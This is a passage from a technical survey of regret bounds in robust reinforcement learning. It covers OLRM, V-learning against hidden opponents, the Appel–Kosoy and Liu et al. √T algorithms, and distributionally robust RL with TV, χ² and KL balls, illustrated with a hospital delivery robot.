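When there are finitely many outcomes and models, a computer can run RUE. Each round takes one convex minimisation per action to set the prices, and one search per model for the closest member of its credal set. But the number of models in a cover can be exponential in the dimension. In the medical example with 10,000 rounds and ε = 1/√T, Appel and Kosoy's bound on the covering number is almost 10⁷⁰. E2D also has to solve a minimax problem in every round.

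*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with Õ(√T) regret for one special case. The arms and the outcomes each fill a Euclidean ball, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis can be any system of linear equations between arm and expected outcome that has a solution for every arm and stays clear of tangency. The algorithm stores a single ellipsoid, rather than a list of hypotheses, to summarise which combinations of arm and average outcome have been observed so far.

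The learner scores each arm by the minimum, over all outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty for outcomes unlike those seen before. It repeats the arm with the highest score until the average outcome is too surprising, then enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement at least doubles the determinant of the ellipsoid's matrix, so the number of enlargements grows only as log T. A version with blocks of fixed length had regret of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T.

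Small changes to the assumptions make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over finitely many outcomes) or the ball of arms with a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still computationally hard.

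## Robust MDPs learned state by state and the T^(2/3) rate

E2D treats a whole within-episode policy as one action, so the minimax problem it solves in every round can be very large. Planning in a robust MDP takes much less computation because the robust Bellman equation handles one state at a time. Some learning algorithms also work state by state and need little computation, but their worst-case regret bounds against a hidden opponent grow as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

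### Finding out which transitions are adversarial

Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, made the first attempt to learn in a robust MDP. Their learner knows a transition set U(s, a) for every state-action pair. At some pairs, called adversarial, nature may pick a new distribution from U(s, a) at every visit, depending on the full history. Every other pair has one fixed distribution. The learner doesn't know the fixed distributions or which pairs are adversarial, and it sees only the state it reaches.

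The benchmark is the robust value for a planner who knows both. Suppose the known intervals for the hospital corridors are [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8], corridor 1 has a fixed success probability of 0.65, and corridor 2 is adversarial. The benchmark is then 0.65 per delivery, whereas a planner who treats both corridors as adversarial can guarantee only 0.4. Appel and Kosoy regard this setting as a very narrow special case of theirs, because each credal set is either a single distribution or a set that the learner already knows.

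The standard optimistic algorithm, UCRL2, makes the opposite mistake of treating every pair as fixed. Lim and colleagues construct an example in which this fails, and the version here uses the numbers from their experiment. Action 1 gives an average reward of 0.18 per step. Action 3 leads to a lift, which takes the robot either to a good region with a reward of 0.25 per step or to a bad one with a reward of 0.01. Action 2 leads to a junction, from which the robot reaches either the good region or the lift.

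At first, nature sends every trip to the good region, so the robot earns 0.25 per step while it spends n steps on action 2 and n on action 3. Nature then sends every trip from the junction to the lift, and every trip from the lift to the bad region. After n more steps with action 2, the robot has seen the lift lead to the good region half the time, so it values the lift at 0.13. It has seen the junction lead to the good region half the time and to the lift otherwise, so it values the junction at 0.19. This is more than the 0.18 that action 1 earns, so the robot continues with action 2, which now earns 0.01 per step. By this point it has collected 0.03n less than action 1 would have earned. The robot goes wrong because it assumes that the lift behaves the same however the robot reached it.

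The algorithm of Lim and colleagues, called OLRM, begins by treating every pair as fixed, but it keeps checking. It computes an optimistic policy by working backwards through the episode. For pairs that it has marked as adversarial, it uses the worst distribution in U(s, a). For the others it uses the observed frequencies plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. It marks a pair as adversarial if, after n visits,

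Σ (predicted value of the next state − value of the state reached) > 5H √(nS · log factor)

The check concerns values rather than frequencies, so OLRM changes nothing if the robot does as well as predicted, even when nature's choices look nothing like independent draws. In the example, the shortfall at the lift grows in proportion to the number of bad trips, while the threshold grows only as √n, where n is the total number of visits. OLRM would therefore mark the lift after on the order of √n bad trips.

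With high probability, a pair with a fixed distribution never fails the check. An adversarial pair costs the learner at most about H√(nS) before it fails, and afterwards the learner knows the right set to guard against. There are HT visits in total, spread over SA pairs, so the square roots of the visit counts add up to at most √(SA · HT). Multiplying by H√S gives the regret bound

Õ(S H^(3/2) √(AT))

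where S is the number of states, which are the same at every step. This matches the bound for UCRL2 in an ordinary MDP. In a simulation of the example, UCRL2 collected less than the robust policy of the fully informed planner. A version of OLRM for long-run average reward collected more than that policy.

### When the sets are unknown too

The result depends on knowing U(s, a). Lim, Xu and Mannor (2016), in the journal version of the paper, drop this assumption, and Xu (2018), in *Practicable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture slides, gives the details. For each pair the learner now has a nested family of candidate sets, each contained in the next. When a pair fails the check, the learner moves to the smallest set in the family that is compatible with the data. With at most C candidates per pair, regret is of order

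H^(3/2) (√S + √C) √(SAT)

up to logarithms. If the family is a continuum, such as balls of every radius, the bound grows as T^(2/3). A rough calculation gives the same exponent. A grid of C radii costs about √(CT) for the updates and T/C for the gaps between neighbouring radii, and these are equal when C = T^(1/3).

A more recent relative allows arbitrary transitions, but only at Λ fixed steps of each episode. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, measure hindsight regret, which is exponential in H when every step can be adversarial. Their algorithm learns separate behaviour for each possible sequence of events at the adversarial steps, so its regret is exponential only in Λ:

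Õ(H S^Λ √(S A^(Λ+1) T))

With two states, two actions and 30 steps, two of them adversarial, the coefficient of √T is 480. In the 30-step combination lock, the coefficient is at least of order √(2³⁰), or about 33,000. If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, Schlisselberg and colleagues obtain a bound that grows as T^(2/3).

### V-learning against a hidden opponent

In a hidden-opponent Markov game, the learner starts without transition sets. It can't estimate the transition rules, even from infinitely many episodes, because they depend on the opponent's moves, which it never sees. It also can't use Q-learning, the usual method for games, because that method stores a value for every combination of a state, the learner's action and the opponent's action.

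V-learning stores only one value per state. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) present it in *V-Learning* as a way to turn any suitable adversarial bandit algorithm into a reinforcement learning algorithm. It originated in self-play, where one algorithm controls all the players to find an equilibrium. Tian and colleagues adapted it to an opponent who may do anything.

Their version places a small bandit algorithm at every state of every step. All values start at H, the highest possible total, and all actions start with equal probabilities. On its t-th visit to state s at step h, the learner does the following:

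1. Draw an action a from the current distribution for s, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Update the value of s by Vₕ(s) ← (1 − αₜ) Vₕ(s) + αₜ (r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + βₜ), where βₜ is a bonus that shrinks as 1/√t.
3. Report r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) to the bandit algorithm at s as the payoff of a, and let it update its distribution.

For example, suppose the robot takes corridor 1 and finds the lift busy. If a busy lift currently has value 0.5, the bandit at the junction records a payoff of 0.5 for corridor 1. If the lift had been free, the payoff might have been 0.9. The junction's own value affects only decisions one step earlier, not the choice between corridors.

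The proof that the estimates Vₕ are optimistic works by backward induction from the last step. Suppose the estimates at step h + 1 are at least the Nash values. In state s, some distribution over actions guarantees the Nash value of s whatever the opponent does. The bandit algorithm earns almost as much on average as this distribution would have, and the bonus covers the difference, so the estimate for s is also at least its Nash value.

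The opponent enters this argument only through the payoffs. An adversarial bandit algorithm's guarantee depends on the number of its own actions, not on how many hidden moves could have produced the payoffs, so the opponent's number of actions doesn't appear in the regret bound. This matters a lot when there are several opponents, because the number of joint moves grows exponentially with the number of opponents. Ten opponents with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ joint moves, and Tian and colleagues note that earlier bounds grew with this number even for learners who could see every move.

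### The bound and its two terms

The weight αₜ determines how quickly the learner forgets. Tian and colleagues set

αₜ = (GH + 1)/(GH + t)

so that roughly the last t/(GH) visits dominate the average. G is a number of at least 1 that the user chooses, and the regret against the Nash value is at most

Õ( √(G H⁵ S A T) + TH/G + H²S )

where S is the largest number of states at any one step. A large G makes the first term worse, because each bandit algorithm has fewer effective observations. The second term comes from the weights. Over all later visits, the weights of a single observation add up to 1 + 1/(GH), not 1. The surplus applies to values of up to H at each of H steps, which amounts to H/G per episode. In self-play, the surplus multiplies only the gap between an upper and a lower estimate of the same value, and this gap shrinks with time. An arbitrary opponent offers no such symmetry.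 With G = 1, the choice made for self-play, the second term is TH and the bound says nothing.

The best choice is G = (T/(SA))^(1/3)/H, provided that T is at least H³SA. The regret bound is then

Õ( H² (SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + H²S )

With 5 steps, 10 states per step and 2 actions, the leading term after a million episodes is about 0.68 per episode out of a possible 5, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving it takes eight times as many episodes, whereas with a √T rate it would take four times as many.

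The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem states, because it bounds the difference between the optimistic estimates and the learner's actual reward. If the opponent keeps making the same mistake, those estimates can remain well above the Nash value, and the learner then earns more than the benchmark.

### Running averages that lag behind

Tian and colleagues left open whether a better rate was possible. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues used a two-step game, with losses instead of rewards, to show what goes wrong in V-learning. In every round the learner visits the same state at step 2, where it has only one action. The opponent causes no loss there for the first T − T^(2/3) rounds and a loss of 1 in each of the remaining T^(2/3).

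The value of this state is a running average of its losses. After j rounds of the bad phase, the average is

j / (T − T^(2/3) + j)

which never exceeds T^(−1/3). For T = 1,000,000, the bad phase lasts 10,000 rounds, and the average has risen only to 0.01 by the end. The bandit at step 1 receives this average as its feedback, so it records a total loss of about 50 when the true loss is 10,000. If step 1 had offered a way to avoid the state, the bandit would have had almost no reason to take it.

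Forgetting faster reduces the lag but also discards information that the learner needs to tell good actions from slightly worse ones. If the learner remembers about W visits, slow adaptation adds about W to the regret and repeated relearning adds about T/√W. For a million episodes, the two terms are as follows.

| Visits remembered | Cost of slow adaptation | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
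| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The best compromise is W = T^(2/3), with a total cost of the same order.

Liu and colleagues use this trade-off to prove a lower bound on the regret of epoch V-learning, a variant that is easier to analyse. It divides the visits to each state into epochs, each 1 + η times as long as the last. The value of a state stays constant during an epoch. When the epoch ends, the learner recomputes the value from that epoch's data alone and restarts the state's bandit algorithm. For every fixed η up to 1/2, there is a two-step game with a few states and actions in which the expected regret against the Nash value is at least T^(2/3)/192.

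If η is at most T^(−1/3), no epoch is longer than 4T^(2/3) visits. The opponent never changes, and one of the learner's three actions at step 1 is worse than the others by 1/(48 T^(1/3)), which is too small a difference to detect within one epoch. For at least one of the three choices of bad action, the learner takes that action at least a quarter of the time, so its total loss is at least T^(2/3)/192.

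If η is larger, the epochs can be long. One action at step 1 now leads to a risky state, and the other two lead to a safe one. The loss in the risky state is 0 until the opponent switches and 1 from then on. The learner's estimate of this loss stays at 0 until the epoch ends, so the learner keeps visiting the risky state as before. For the worst switching time, the expected loss is at least ηT/90, which exceeds T^(2/3)/90.

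### Adapting to how much the opponent changes

The lower bound applies to epoch V-learning with a fixed η, not to every algorithm for the game. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues had already found a way to vary η during the run. They measure how much the opponent changes by a number C, which adds up, over all steps and episodes, the distance between the opponent's actual behaviour and one fixed minimax policy. C is 0 if the opponent never changes and at most HT in any case. Leaving out factors of H, S and A, they bound the empirical Nash-value regret of epoch V-learning by

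Õ( ηC + √(T/η) )

Against a fixed opponent, η = 1/H gives a hindsight regret of Õ(√(H⁵SAT)), where S is the total number of states across all steps. This was the first √T bound for any form of V-learning in a fixed environment. When C is known and η is chosen optimally, the bound is √T + (CT)^(1/3). This is of order √T when C is at most about √T, and rises to T^(2/3) when C is of order T.

The learner does not know C. Moreover, C can be of order T even if the opponent switches only once, halfway through. The final algorithm therefore runs epoch V-learning in a series of trials and compares the rewards it predicted with those it collected. In most trials η is 1/H. If the shortfall in such a trial exceeds what a fixed opponent could cause, the opponent must have switched policies, and the algorithm starts afresh. After a certain number of these restarts (4 in the first block, 16 in the second,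 and so on), it tries a smaller η, which suits a larger C. If L is the number of policy switches plus one, the regret is

Õ( min { √T + (CT)^(1/3), √(LT) } )

without any tuning. In the two games of the lower bound, the opponent switches at most once, so L is at most 2 and this algorithm's regret is only of order √T. Its guarantee against an opponent who changes constantly is still T^(2/3). The November paper removed that exception with a different algorithm, which reaches √T against every opponent but needs exponential time and memory.

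## Two routes to the √T rate in robust MDPs

Two algorithms avoid the lag in V-learning's running averages and achieve regret of order √T. Appel and Kosoy apply E2D to whole episodes and estimate the transition sets with a betting market. The learner in the November paper by Liu and colleagues keeps a huge number of fixed predictions and changes only how much it relies on each, without estimating any transitions. The two results use different benchmarks, and neither algorithm is practical to run.

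### An episode as one decision

In Appel and Kosoy's robust MDPs, the transition set for each step, state and action contains joint distributions over the next reward and the next state. E2D chooses among Markov policies, which give a distribution over actions for every step and state. The credal set for a policy contains every trajectory distribution that nature can produce by choosing from the transition sets. Nature's choice may depend on the whole episode so far, including the action the learner has just drawn. S is the number of states at each step.

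The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so a bound also needs a scale for the total reward. A robust MDP is 1-bounded if nature has a strategy that keeps the expected remaining reward at 1 or less from every step, state and action, whatever the learner does. No policy can then guarantee more than 1 from any point onwards, though the rewards actually received may total more. For example, if a robot makes five deliveries per episode and each guarantees 0.1 but may yield 1, the guaranteed total is 0.5 and the condition holds. If each delivery guarantees 0.3, the guaranteed total is 1.5, and all rewards must first be divided by at least 1.5.

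To bound the fuzzy DEC, Appel and Kosoy replace the Hellinger distance between whole outcomes with a measure of misfit that splits up by step. They draw a trajectory from the belief. At each step they take the squared distance from the belief's distribution over the next reward and state to the model's transition set, and they add these up. With this misfit, the fuzzy DEC is at most

2 √(2(HSA + 1)) · ε

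The proof treats each state as a bandit with A arms, whose rewards are the belief's predictions of future reward. In such a bandit, regret exceeds γ times the information gained by at most A/(4γ). But the learner gets information about a state only if it reaches it, which has probability P under the belief. The proof therefore replaces γ with γP/8, and the maximum excess becomes 2A/(γP). It adds this amount to the state's value as an exploration bonus. The learner receives the bonus only with probability P, so P cancels in the expected bonus. The expected bonuses add up to at most 2(HSA + 1)/γ, where the 1 accounts for the start of the episode. Adding γε² and choosing the best γ gives the bound.

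The policy depends on the bonuses, the bonuses depend on the visit probabilities, and the visit probabilities depend on the policy. Despite this circularity, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy is consistent with the bonuses it produces, as long as the belief varies continuously with the policy. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that policy. The 1-bounded condition limits the bonuses because once a state's value including bonuses reaches 1, the learner is already as optimistic about that state as any model in the class could justify.

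### One inequality per state

The estimator is a bigger problem because a transition set can be any closed convex set of distributions, and no fixed number of parameters can describe every such set. Even polygons need more parameters as they gain corners. The class of 1-bounded robust MDPs therefore has infinite dimension, and the covering argument that extends RUE to infinite classes gives no useful bound.

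Appel and Kosoy get round this by replacing each model with a much simpler one, which they call a partial halfspace model. For every step and state, it recommends one action and imposes one linear inequality on what follows:

E[r + f(s′)] ≥ c

Here f assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible next state s′, and c is also between 0 and 1. After any other action, the model allows everything.

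To find the replacement for a robust MDP M, take a deterministic optimal policy and its guaranteed values V. The surrogate recommends that policy's action in every state, and its inequality is

E[r + Vₕ₊₁(s′)] ≥ Vₕ(s)

In the hospital example, with a value of 0.9 for a free lift and 0.5 for a busy one, corridor 1 guarantees an expected value of 0.62 and corridor 2 guarantees 0.66. The surrogate recommends corridor 2 and requires an expected continuation value of at least 0.66. It drops the upper limit of 0.8 on the probability of a free lift, and everything about corridor 1. If the lift can also be broken, with a value of 0.1, the surrogate allows a case that the original model rules out, in which the lift is free with probability 0.7 and broken with probability 0.3, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

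Low regret against the surrogate still implies low regret against M. If M is true, so is the surrogate, because Vₕ(s) is by definition the worst expected value that M allows after the recommended action. The surrogate also has the same maximin value as M, because by backward induction its recommended actions guarantee exactly V, and after any other action nature may give zero reward and move the learner to the worst state. The learner doesn't need to know V in advance, since the class contains a surrogate for every possible V.

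A partial halfspace model specifies S + 1 numbers and one recommended action for each step and state, so the class has finite dimension. RUE would need a bettor for every combination of inequalities across the MDP. Appel and Kosoy instead use one bettor for each combination of step, state, action and rounded inequality. Each bettor bets only when the learner takes its action in its state at its step.

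This creates a problem, because the misfit is an average over the trajectories the market predicts, while these bettors earn money only on real visits. Suppose the market predicts that the robot will often pass through the basement, and its prices for what happens there are badly wrong. If the robot never goes to the basement, no bettor on basement transitions can profit, yet the error adds to the misfit every time. Another group of bettors therefore bets against visits to each state, with stakes proportional to the price error there. These bettors grow rich if the market keeps overestimating visits to a badly priced state. A pessimistic bettor guards against overestimates of the total reward, as in RUE.

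The estimator's inaccuracy β is of order HS² log T, apart from a smaller term with log(1/δ), and its optimism is of order H√T. E2D uses ε = √(β/T), so its regret is of order

T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = H √(S³AT)

up to logarithms. This bound holds for every 1-bounded robust MDP, because each has a surrogate in the smaller class.

### Candidate tables of future loss

Liu and colleagues work with losses between 0 and 1 per step, and their S counts the states of all steps together. Their learner keeps a set of candidate tables. A table v contains one number v(s) for each state, which predicts the loss from there to the end of the episode, divided by H. The entries are multiples of 1/(HT), so there are N ≤ (HT + 1)^S tables. One of them agrees with the empirical Nash values to within 1/T after the first step. (The entries for first-step states are fixed at 0, since a table could otherwise promise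 a low loss at the start without any support from its later predictions.)

The learner has a global weight w(v) for each table. For every table and state, it also has a distribution π(a | s, v) over actions, which it learns on the assumption that v is correct. In state s it combines these distributions with local mixing weights q(v | s), and plays

μ(a | s) = Σ q(v | s) π(a | s, v)

where the sum runs over all tables. The local weights may differ from state to state.

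After a step from s to s′ with loss ℓ, the feedback on v is

g = (q(v | s) / w(v)) · [ℓ/H + v(s′) − v(s)]

The bracket is called a Bellman residual. It is the loss that followed s plus a table's prediction for s′, minus the same table's prediction for s. Suppose a table predicts 0.2 at a junction, 0.1 at a free lift and 0.5 at a busy one. If the step to the lift incurs no loss, the residual is 0.3 when the lift is busy and −0.1 when it is free. If the lift is busy more than a quarter of the time, the average residual is positive, which means the table's prediction at the junction was too low.

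Using these residuals, the learner multiplies π(a | s, v) by exp(−λg), where λ is a learning rate, and rescales the result. It also lowers the weights of tables with high losses relative to their predictions. The update averages feedback according to w, but the learner acted according to q, so the factor q/w converts the first average into the second.

For the proof, Liu and colleagues first consider regret against the Nash value and assume that the learner sees the expected residual for every action. Let v* be the table of Nash values, and let L be the learner's expected loss in an episode, divided by H. If V* is the Nash value in losses, then L − V*/H is the sum of three differences:

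- the learner's average feedback minus the feedback for v* with the Nash policy,
- L minus the learner's average feedback,
- the feedback for v* with the Nash policy minus V*/H.

The last difference is at most 0 on average. After the first step, the Nash policy keeps the expected loss at or below the prediction of v*, whatever the opponent does, so the residuals are not positive. At the first step, the table's entry is 0 and the learner sets q = w, so the average feedback is at most V*/H.

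Standard theory for this kind of update bounds the sum of the first differences by

S (ln N + ln A)/λ + λ · (total cost)

where the cost of visiting state s is Σ q(v | s)²/w(v). It measures how much the factor q/w magnifies the feedback.

### Choosing the mix in each state

The remaining difference, L minus the learner's average feedback, is called drift. We can think of the learner as drawing a table u from the mix in each state, then drawing an action from that table's distribution. When the learner reaches the next state s′, the drift is the average prediction for s′ under the mix at s′, minus u(s′).

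Suppose one table predicts 0.1 for the lift and 0.5 for the ramp, and another predicts the reverse. Each table sends the robot to the place with its lower prediction, so the first sends it to the lift and the second to the ramp. If the learner gives both tables a weight of one half everywhere, the average prediction is 0.3 wherever the robot arrives, but the table that sent it there predicted 0.1. The drift is 0.2 in every such episode, which would add up to linear regret. There is no drift if the learner relies only on the first table at the lift and only on the second at the ramp.

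In general, giving all local weight to the table with the lowest prediction for the current state makes the drift zero or negative. But that table may have a very small global weight. If w(v) = 0.01, the penalty for relying on it alone is 1/0.01 = 100, compared with 1 for q = w, and the feedback becomes very noisy.

Before each episode, the learner therefore chooses q to minimise

max over transition rules of [drift + λ · cost]

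The maximum is over all conceivable transition rules. Past episodes can't rule any of them out, because the opponent may have a hidden move that it has never used. Liu and colleagues prove that the minimum is still at most 2Sλ if λ ≤ 1/(2S).

The main idea is to mix over a pool G of tables in proportion to their global weights. If these weights add up to m(G), the mix costs 1/m(G). For a state s at the last step, let U be the minimum over all pools of

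(average prediction for s in G) + 2λ/m(G)

This U is at least the worst-case sum of drift and cost that the learner still faces in s, counted before subtracting the prediction of the table that led there. Since no pool gives less than U, every pool satisfies

Σ w(v) (U − v(s)) ≤ 2λ, summed over the tables in G

Now let G consist of all tables that predict less than U. The inequality then bounds the tables' average shortfall from U, using the global weights, so a table can fall far short only if its weight is small. Working backwards through the episode, we find that each state adds at most 2λ to this average, so the total over all S states is at most 2Sλ. We use the global weights because the learner mixes by them at the first step.

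### From the sketch to the full bound

Putting the parts together, the expected regret divided by H is at most

S (ln N + ln A)/λ + 2SλT

Since ln N is about S ln(HT), the two terms are of order S²/λ and SλT up to logarithms. The best choice, λ = √(S/T), gives a regret of Õ(H S^(3/2) √T).

The full algorithm sees only the loss and next state for the action it took. It has to estimate the other residuals by dividing what it sees by slightly more than the probability of the action, which raises the limit on drift plus cost to 2S(A + 1)λ. Liu and colleagues recover part of this loss by changing how quickly the global weights move. Only H of the S states occur in any episode, so the term S ln N can be replaced by H ln N. The two main terms are now HS/λ and ASλT. Balancing them and multiplying by H gives

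Õ( H^(3/2) S √(AT) )

This bound holds with high probability for empirical Nash-value regret. The opponent may choose its policy for an episode after seeing the learner's policy, but not the learner's random draws. The empirical Nash values depend on the opponent's later play, so nobody can identify the right table during the run. The proof still works because it compares the learner with every table at once, which allows the right one to be picked afterwards. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced the development of both the algorithm and its analysis.

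### Comparing the two bounds

The bounds scale rewards and count states differently, which makes them look further apart than they are. To compare them, let S be the number of states per step and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Appel and Kosoy's bound then gains a factor of H, because we must divide the rewards by about H to make every such robust MDP 1-bounded. In the bound of Liu and colleagues, the number of states becomes HS.

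| | Episode as one decision | Candidate tables |
|---|---|---|
| What nature sees before it moves | The learner's policy, the episode so far and the current move | The learner's policy and the current state, but not the current move |
| Nature's memory within an episode | Unrestricted | None |
| Benchmark | Maximin value when nature moves second | Empirical Nash value with simultaneous moves |
| Reward scale | Guaranteed total of at most 1 | Loss of at most 1 per step |
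| Meaning of S | States per step | States over all steps |
| Bound as published | H √(S³AT) | H^(3/2) S √(AT) |
| Bound in common units | H² √(S³AT) | H^(5/2) S √(AT) |
| With H = 5, S = 10, A = 2 | 1,118 √T | 791 √T |

When both bounds are in the same units, the bound for candidate tables is smaller if each step has more states than the episode has steps. But if an episode has a single reward at the end, Appel and Kosoy's bound needs no rescaling and is smaller by a factor of H.

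Neither √T bound is useful for short runs. With the numbers in the last row, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the T^(2/3) bound of Tian and colleagues is lower than the candidate-table bound until about 2.5 million episodes and lower than the other √T bound until about 20 million.

Appel and Kosoy's theorem does not imply the result of Liu and colleagues because its benchmark can be much lower. In matching pennies, a learner can guarantee only 0 if nature sees its coin, so a learner who always shows heads has no regret against that value. If the opponent always shows tails, the same learner has regret T/2 against the Nash value of 1/2. Treating a randomised policy as one action does not remove this gap, since the transition sets still belong to individual moves and nature chooses after the draw. As Liu and colleagues had pointed out in February, the √T bound for the turn-based game,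 where nature moves second, therefore left the question open for simultaneous moves.

The two benchmarks can also coincide. If the opponent shows heads with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the learner can guarantee 0.6 under either order of moves by always showing heads. If the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, the learner can guarantee 0.3 when the opponent moves second and 0.5 when they move simultaneously. Against an opponent who never changes policy, the learner faces an ordinary MDP, and both theorems bound its hindsight regret.

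In the other direction, the obstacle is that nature can remember earlier steps. A nature that reacts only to the learner's current move fits into a hidden-opponent game if we count a complete list of responses, one for each possible move of the learner, as a single move of the opponent. This gives the opponent many more moves, but the bound doesn't depend on their number, and the Nash value of the new game equals the robust value. However, the theorem of Liu and colleagues requires the opponent to fix its policy before the episode, and the policy can depend only on the step and state. A nurse who blocks the lift because the robot got in the way two steps earlier violates this condition unless the state records the encounter. Appel and Kosoy's theorem allows such behaviour.

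### Computing time and visible opponents

The rate √T is optimal for both benchmarks, since ordinary MDPs are a special case. For candidate tables, the dependence on A is also optimal. If S counts all states, the standard lower bound for episodic MDPs is of order H√(SAT), so the upper bound of Liu and colleagues is too large by at most a factor of √(HS). With 5 steps and 50 states in total, this factor is about 16. A sharper analysis might remove it, or hidden opponents might make learning harder than in an ordinary MDP.

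The larger problem is computation. The number N of candidate tables is exponential in S. The algorithm has to store about SAN numbers, and its running time over T episodes is of order

S² T N^(7/2)

up to logarithms. Even with 10 states in total, 5 steps and 10,000 episodes, the limit on N is about 10⁴⁷. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has to solve a minimax problem over all Markov policies and all surviving models before every episode, and the number of bettors in its market is also exponential in S.

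Appel and Kosoy asked in 2025 whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret of order √T that depends polynomially on H, S and A. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed the corresponding question for hidden-opponent games as open. Existing polynomial-time algorithms for these games, such as V-learning, guarantee only regret of order T^(2/3) against an opponent who keeps changing.

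The answer is known if the learner can see the opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy cite a polynomial-time algorithm for that case whose regret against the Nash value grows as √T. Unlike the bounds for hidden opponents, its bound also grows with the number of the opponent's actions, to the power 3/2. Seeing the moves lets the learner estimate what each pair of moves leads to and then solve the estimated game backwards, one state at a time. The hospital robot would have to record what every nurse and visitor did at each junction, as well as whether the lift was busy.

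## Regret when data come from a nominal model and the policy must survive nearby ones

In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, all the data come from the nominal model, but regret is the shortfall in robust value. A policy's robust value is its expected total reward under the worst transition probabilities in a ball around the nominal ones. Each episode has H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1.

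The hospital robot must start every simulated run at the pharmacy and can reach other places only by driving there. Most of the difficulty comes from this restriction, which does not apply to a learner that can query the simulator at any state.

### Three kinds of ball

Let q be the nominal distribution over next states for some state and action. Nature may replace it with any distribution p in a ball of radius ρ, and it chooses separately for each step, state and action. The three usual balls are based on total variation (TV), the chi-squared divergence (χ²) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

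TV: ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)| ≤ ρ

χ²: Σ (p(s) − q(s))² / q(s) ≤ ρ

KL: Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)) ≤ ρ

Suppose the lift either works or fails, and failure is worse for the robot. With ρ = 0.2, nature can raise the probability of failure to the following values.

| Nominal probability of failure | TV | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.054 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

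In the TV ball, nature can always add 0.2 to the failure probability. In the χ² ball, it can raise a failure probability of q to q + √(ρq(1 − q)), so rare failures stay fairly rare. The KL ball has no simple formula, but one of the same radius can make a 1% failure twelve times as frequent. In the last row, nature cannot create an outcome that never happens in training if the ball is χ² or KL, because p/q would be infinite. It can in the TV ball, unless one adds a rule against it, as some papers do.

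### When the worst case leaves the training data

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call the problem in the last row "support shift" and prove that it can make learning impossible. Their example has three steps and two states, a good one and a bad one. Each step earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. The learner starts in the good state, and in the nominal model it stays there whatever it does. From the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability, say, 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, but the learner does not know which action is which.

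With a TV ball of radius 0.2, nature can move the learner from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.2. It can also lower the probability of returning to the good state to 0.7 under the right action and 0.1 under the wrong one. A policy that would take the right action in the bad state has a robust value of 2.58, compared with 2.46 for one that would take the wrong action. Training never reaches the bad state, so the learner earns the maximum reward throughout, and its data are the same whichever action is right. Any learner therefore loses at least 0.06 per episode on average in one of the two versions of the problem, however long it trains.

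For a general radius ρ, the loss per episode is proportional to ρ. Lu and colleagues combine such examples into longer episodes and obtain a regret lower bound of order ρHT.

Being able to reach the bad state in training does not help much if the chance of reaching it is tiny. If the nominal model moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 2^(−H), the learner needs exponentially many episodes in H to see the bad state even once. A 2022 paper by Dong and colleagues claimed regret of order √T for TV balls, assuming that every state can follow every other. Lu and colleagues found that its proof misuses a lemma, and a second group later found errors in the version published in 2024.

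### Two assumptions that restore learning

Lu and colleagues rule out their own example by assuming that some state has a robust value of zero even under the best policy, a condition they call vanishing minimal value. Since rewards are never negative, nothing the learner does in such a state can matter, so it does not need data from there. With a TV ball, the worst case shifts probability from the most valuable next states to this zero-value state. It need not send the learner to an unfamiliar state where a good decision could still earn reward.

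The assumption holds if the MDP has fail states, which earn nothing and which the learner cannot leave, such as the state of a robot that has fallen down the stairs. Lu and colleagues apply their method to a warehouse that orders stock for uncertain demand and enters a permanent emergency state if its backlog of orders grows too large. The assumption fails when the learner can recover from every mishap and still earn something, as in the two-state example. Adding an unreachable fail state to an ordinary MDP doesn't change any values, but adding one to a robust MDP with a TV ball changes the problem, because nature can then send the learner there.

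The second assumption is about how often the learner visits each state. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) define the supremal visitation ratio C as the largest value, over all policies, steps and states, of

(probability of being in the state under the policy's worst case) / (probability of being there in the nominal model)

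They assume that C is at most polynomial in H, S and A. This rules out states that are common in the worst case but almost absent from training. C is infinite in the two-state example and 1 in an ordinary MDP. Unlike the assumption that the minimal value vanishes, this one makes sense for all three balls.

Neither assumption implies the other. If training never reaches a fail state but some model in the TV ball does, the minimal value is zero and C is infinite. Conversely, C can be small in an MDP where every state has positive value.

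### Optimistic robust value iteration

The algorithms for this problem share one plan, which adapts a standard method for ordinary MDPs. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

1. Estimate the nominal transition probabilities from the counts so far.
2. Working backwards from the last step, compute for each state and action the reward plus the worst expected next value in a ball around the estimate, plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits n. Cap the result at the largest possible value.
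3. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, run this policy in the nominal model for one episode and add the data to the counts.

Step 2 contains a minimum over infinitely many distributions, but each ball has a dual form that replaces it with a maximum over a single number η. Let V be the value of the next state. For the TV ball, the worst expected value equals

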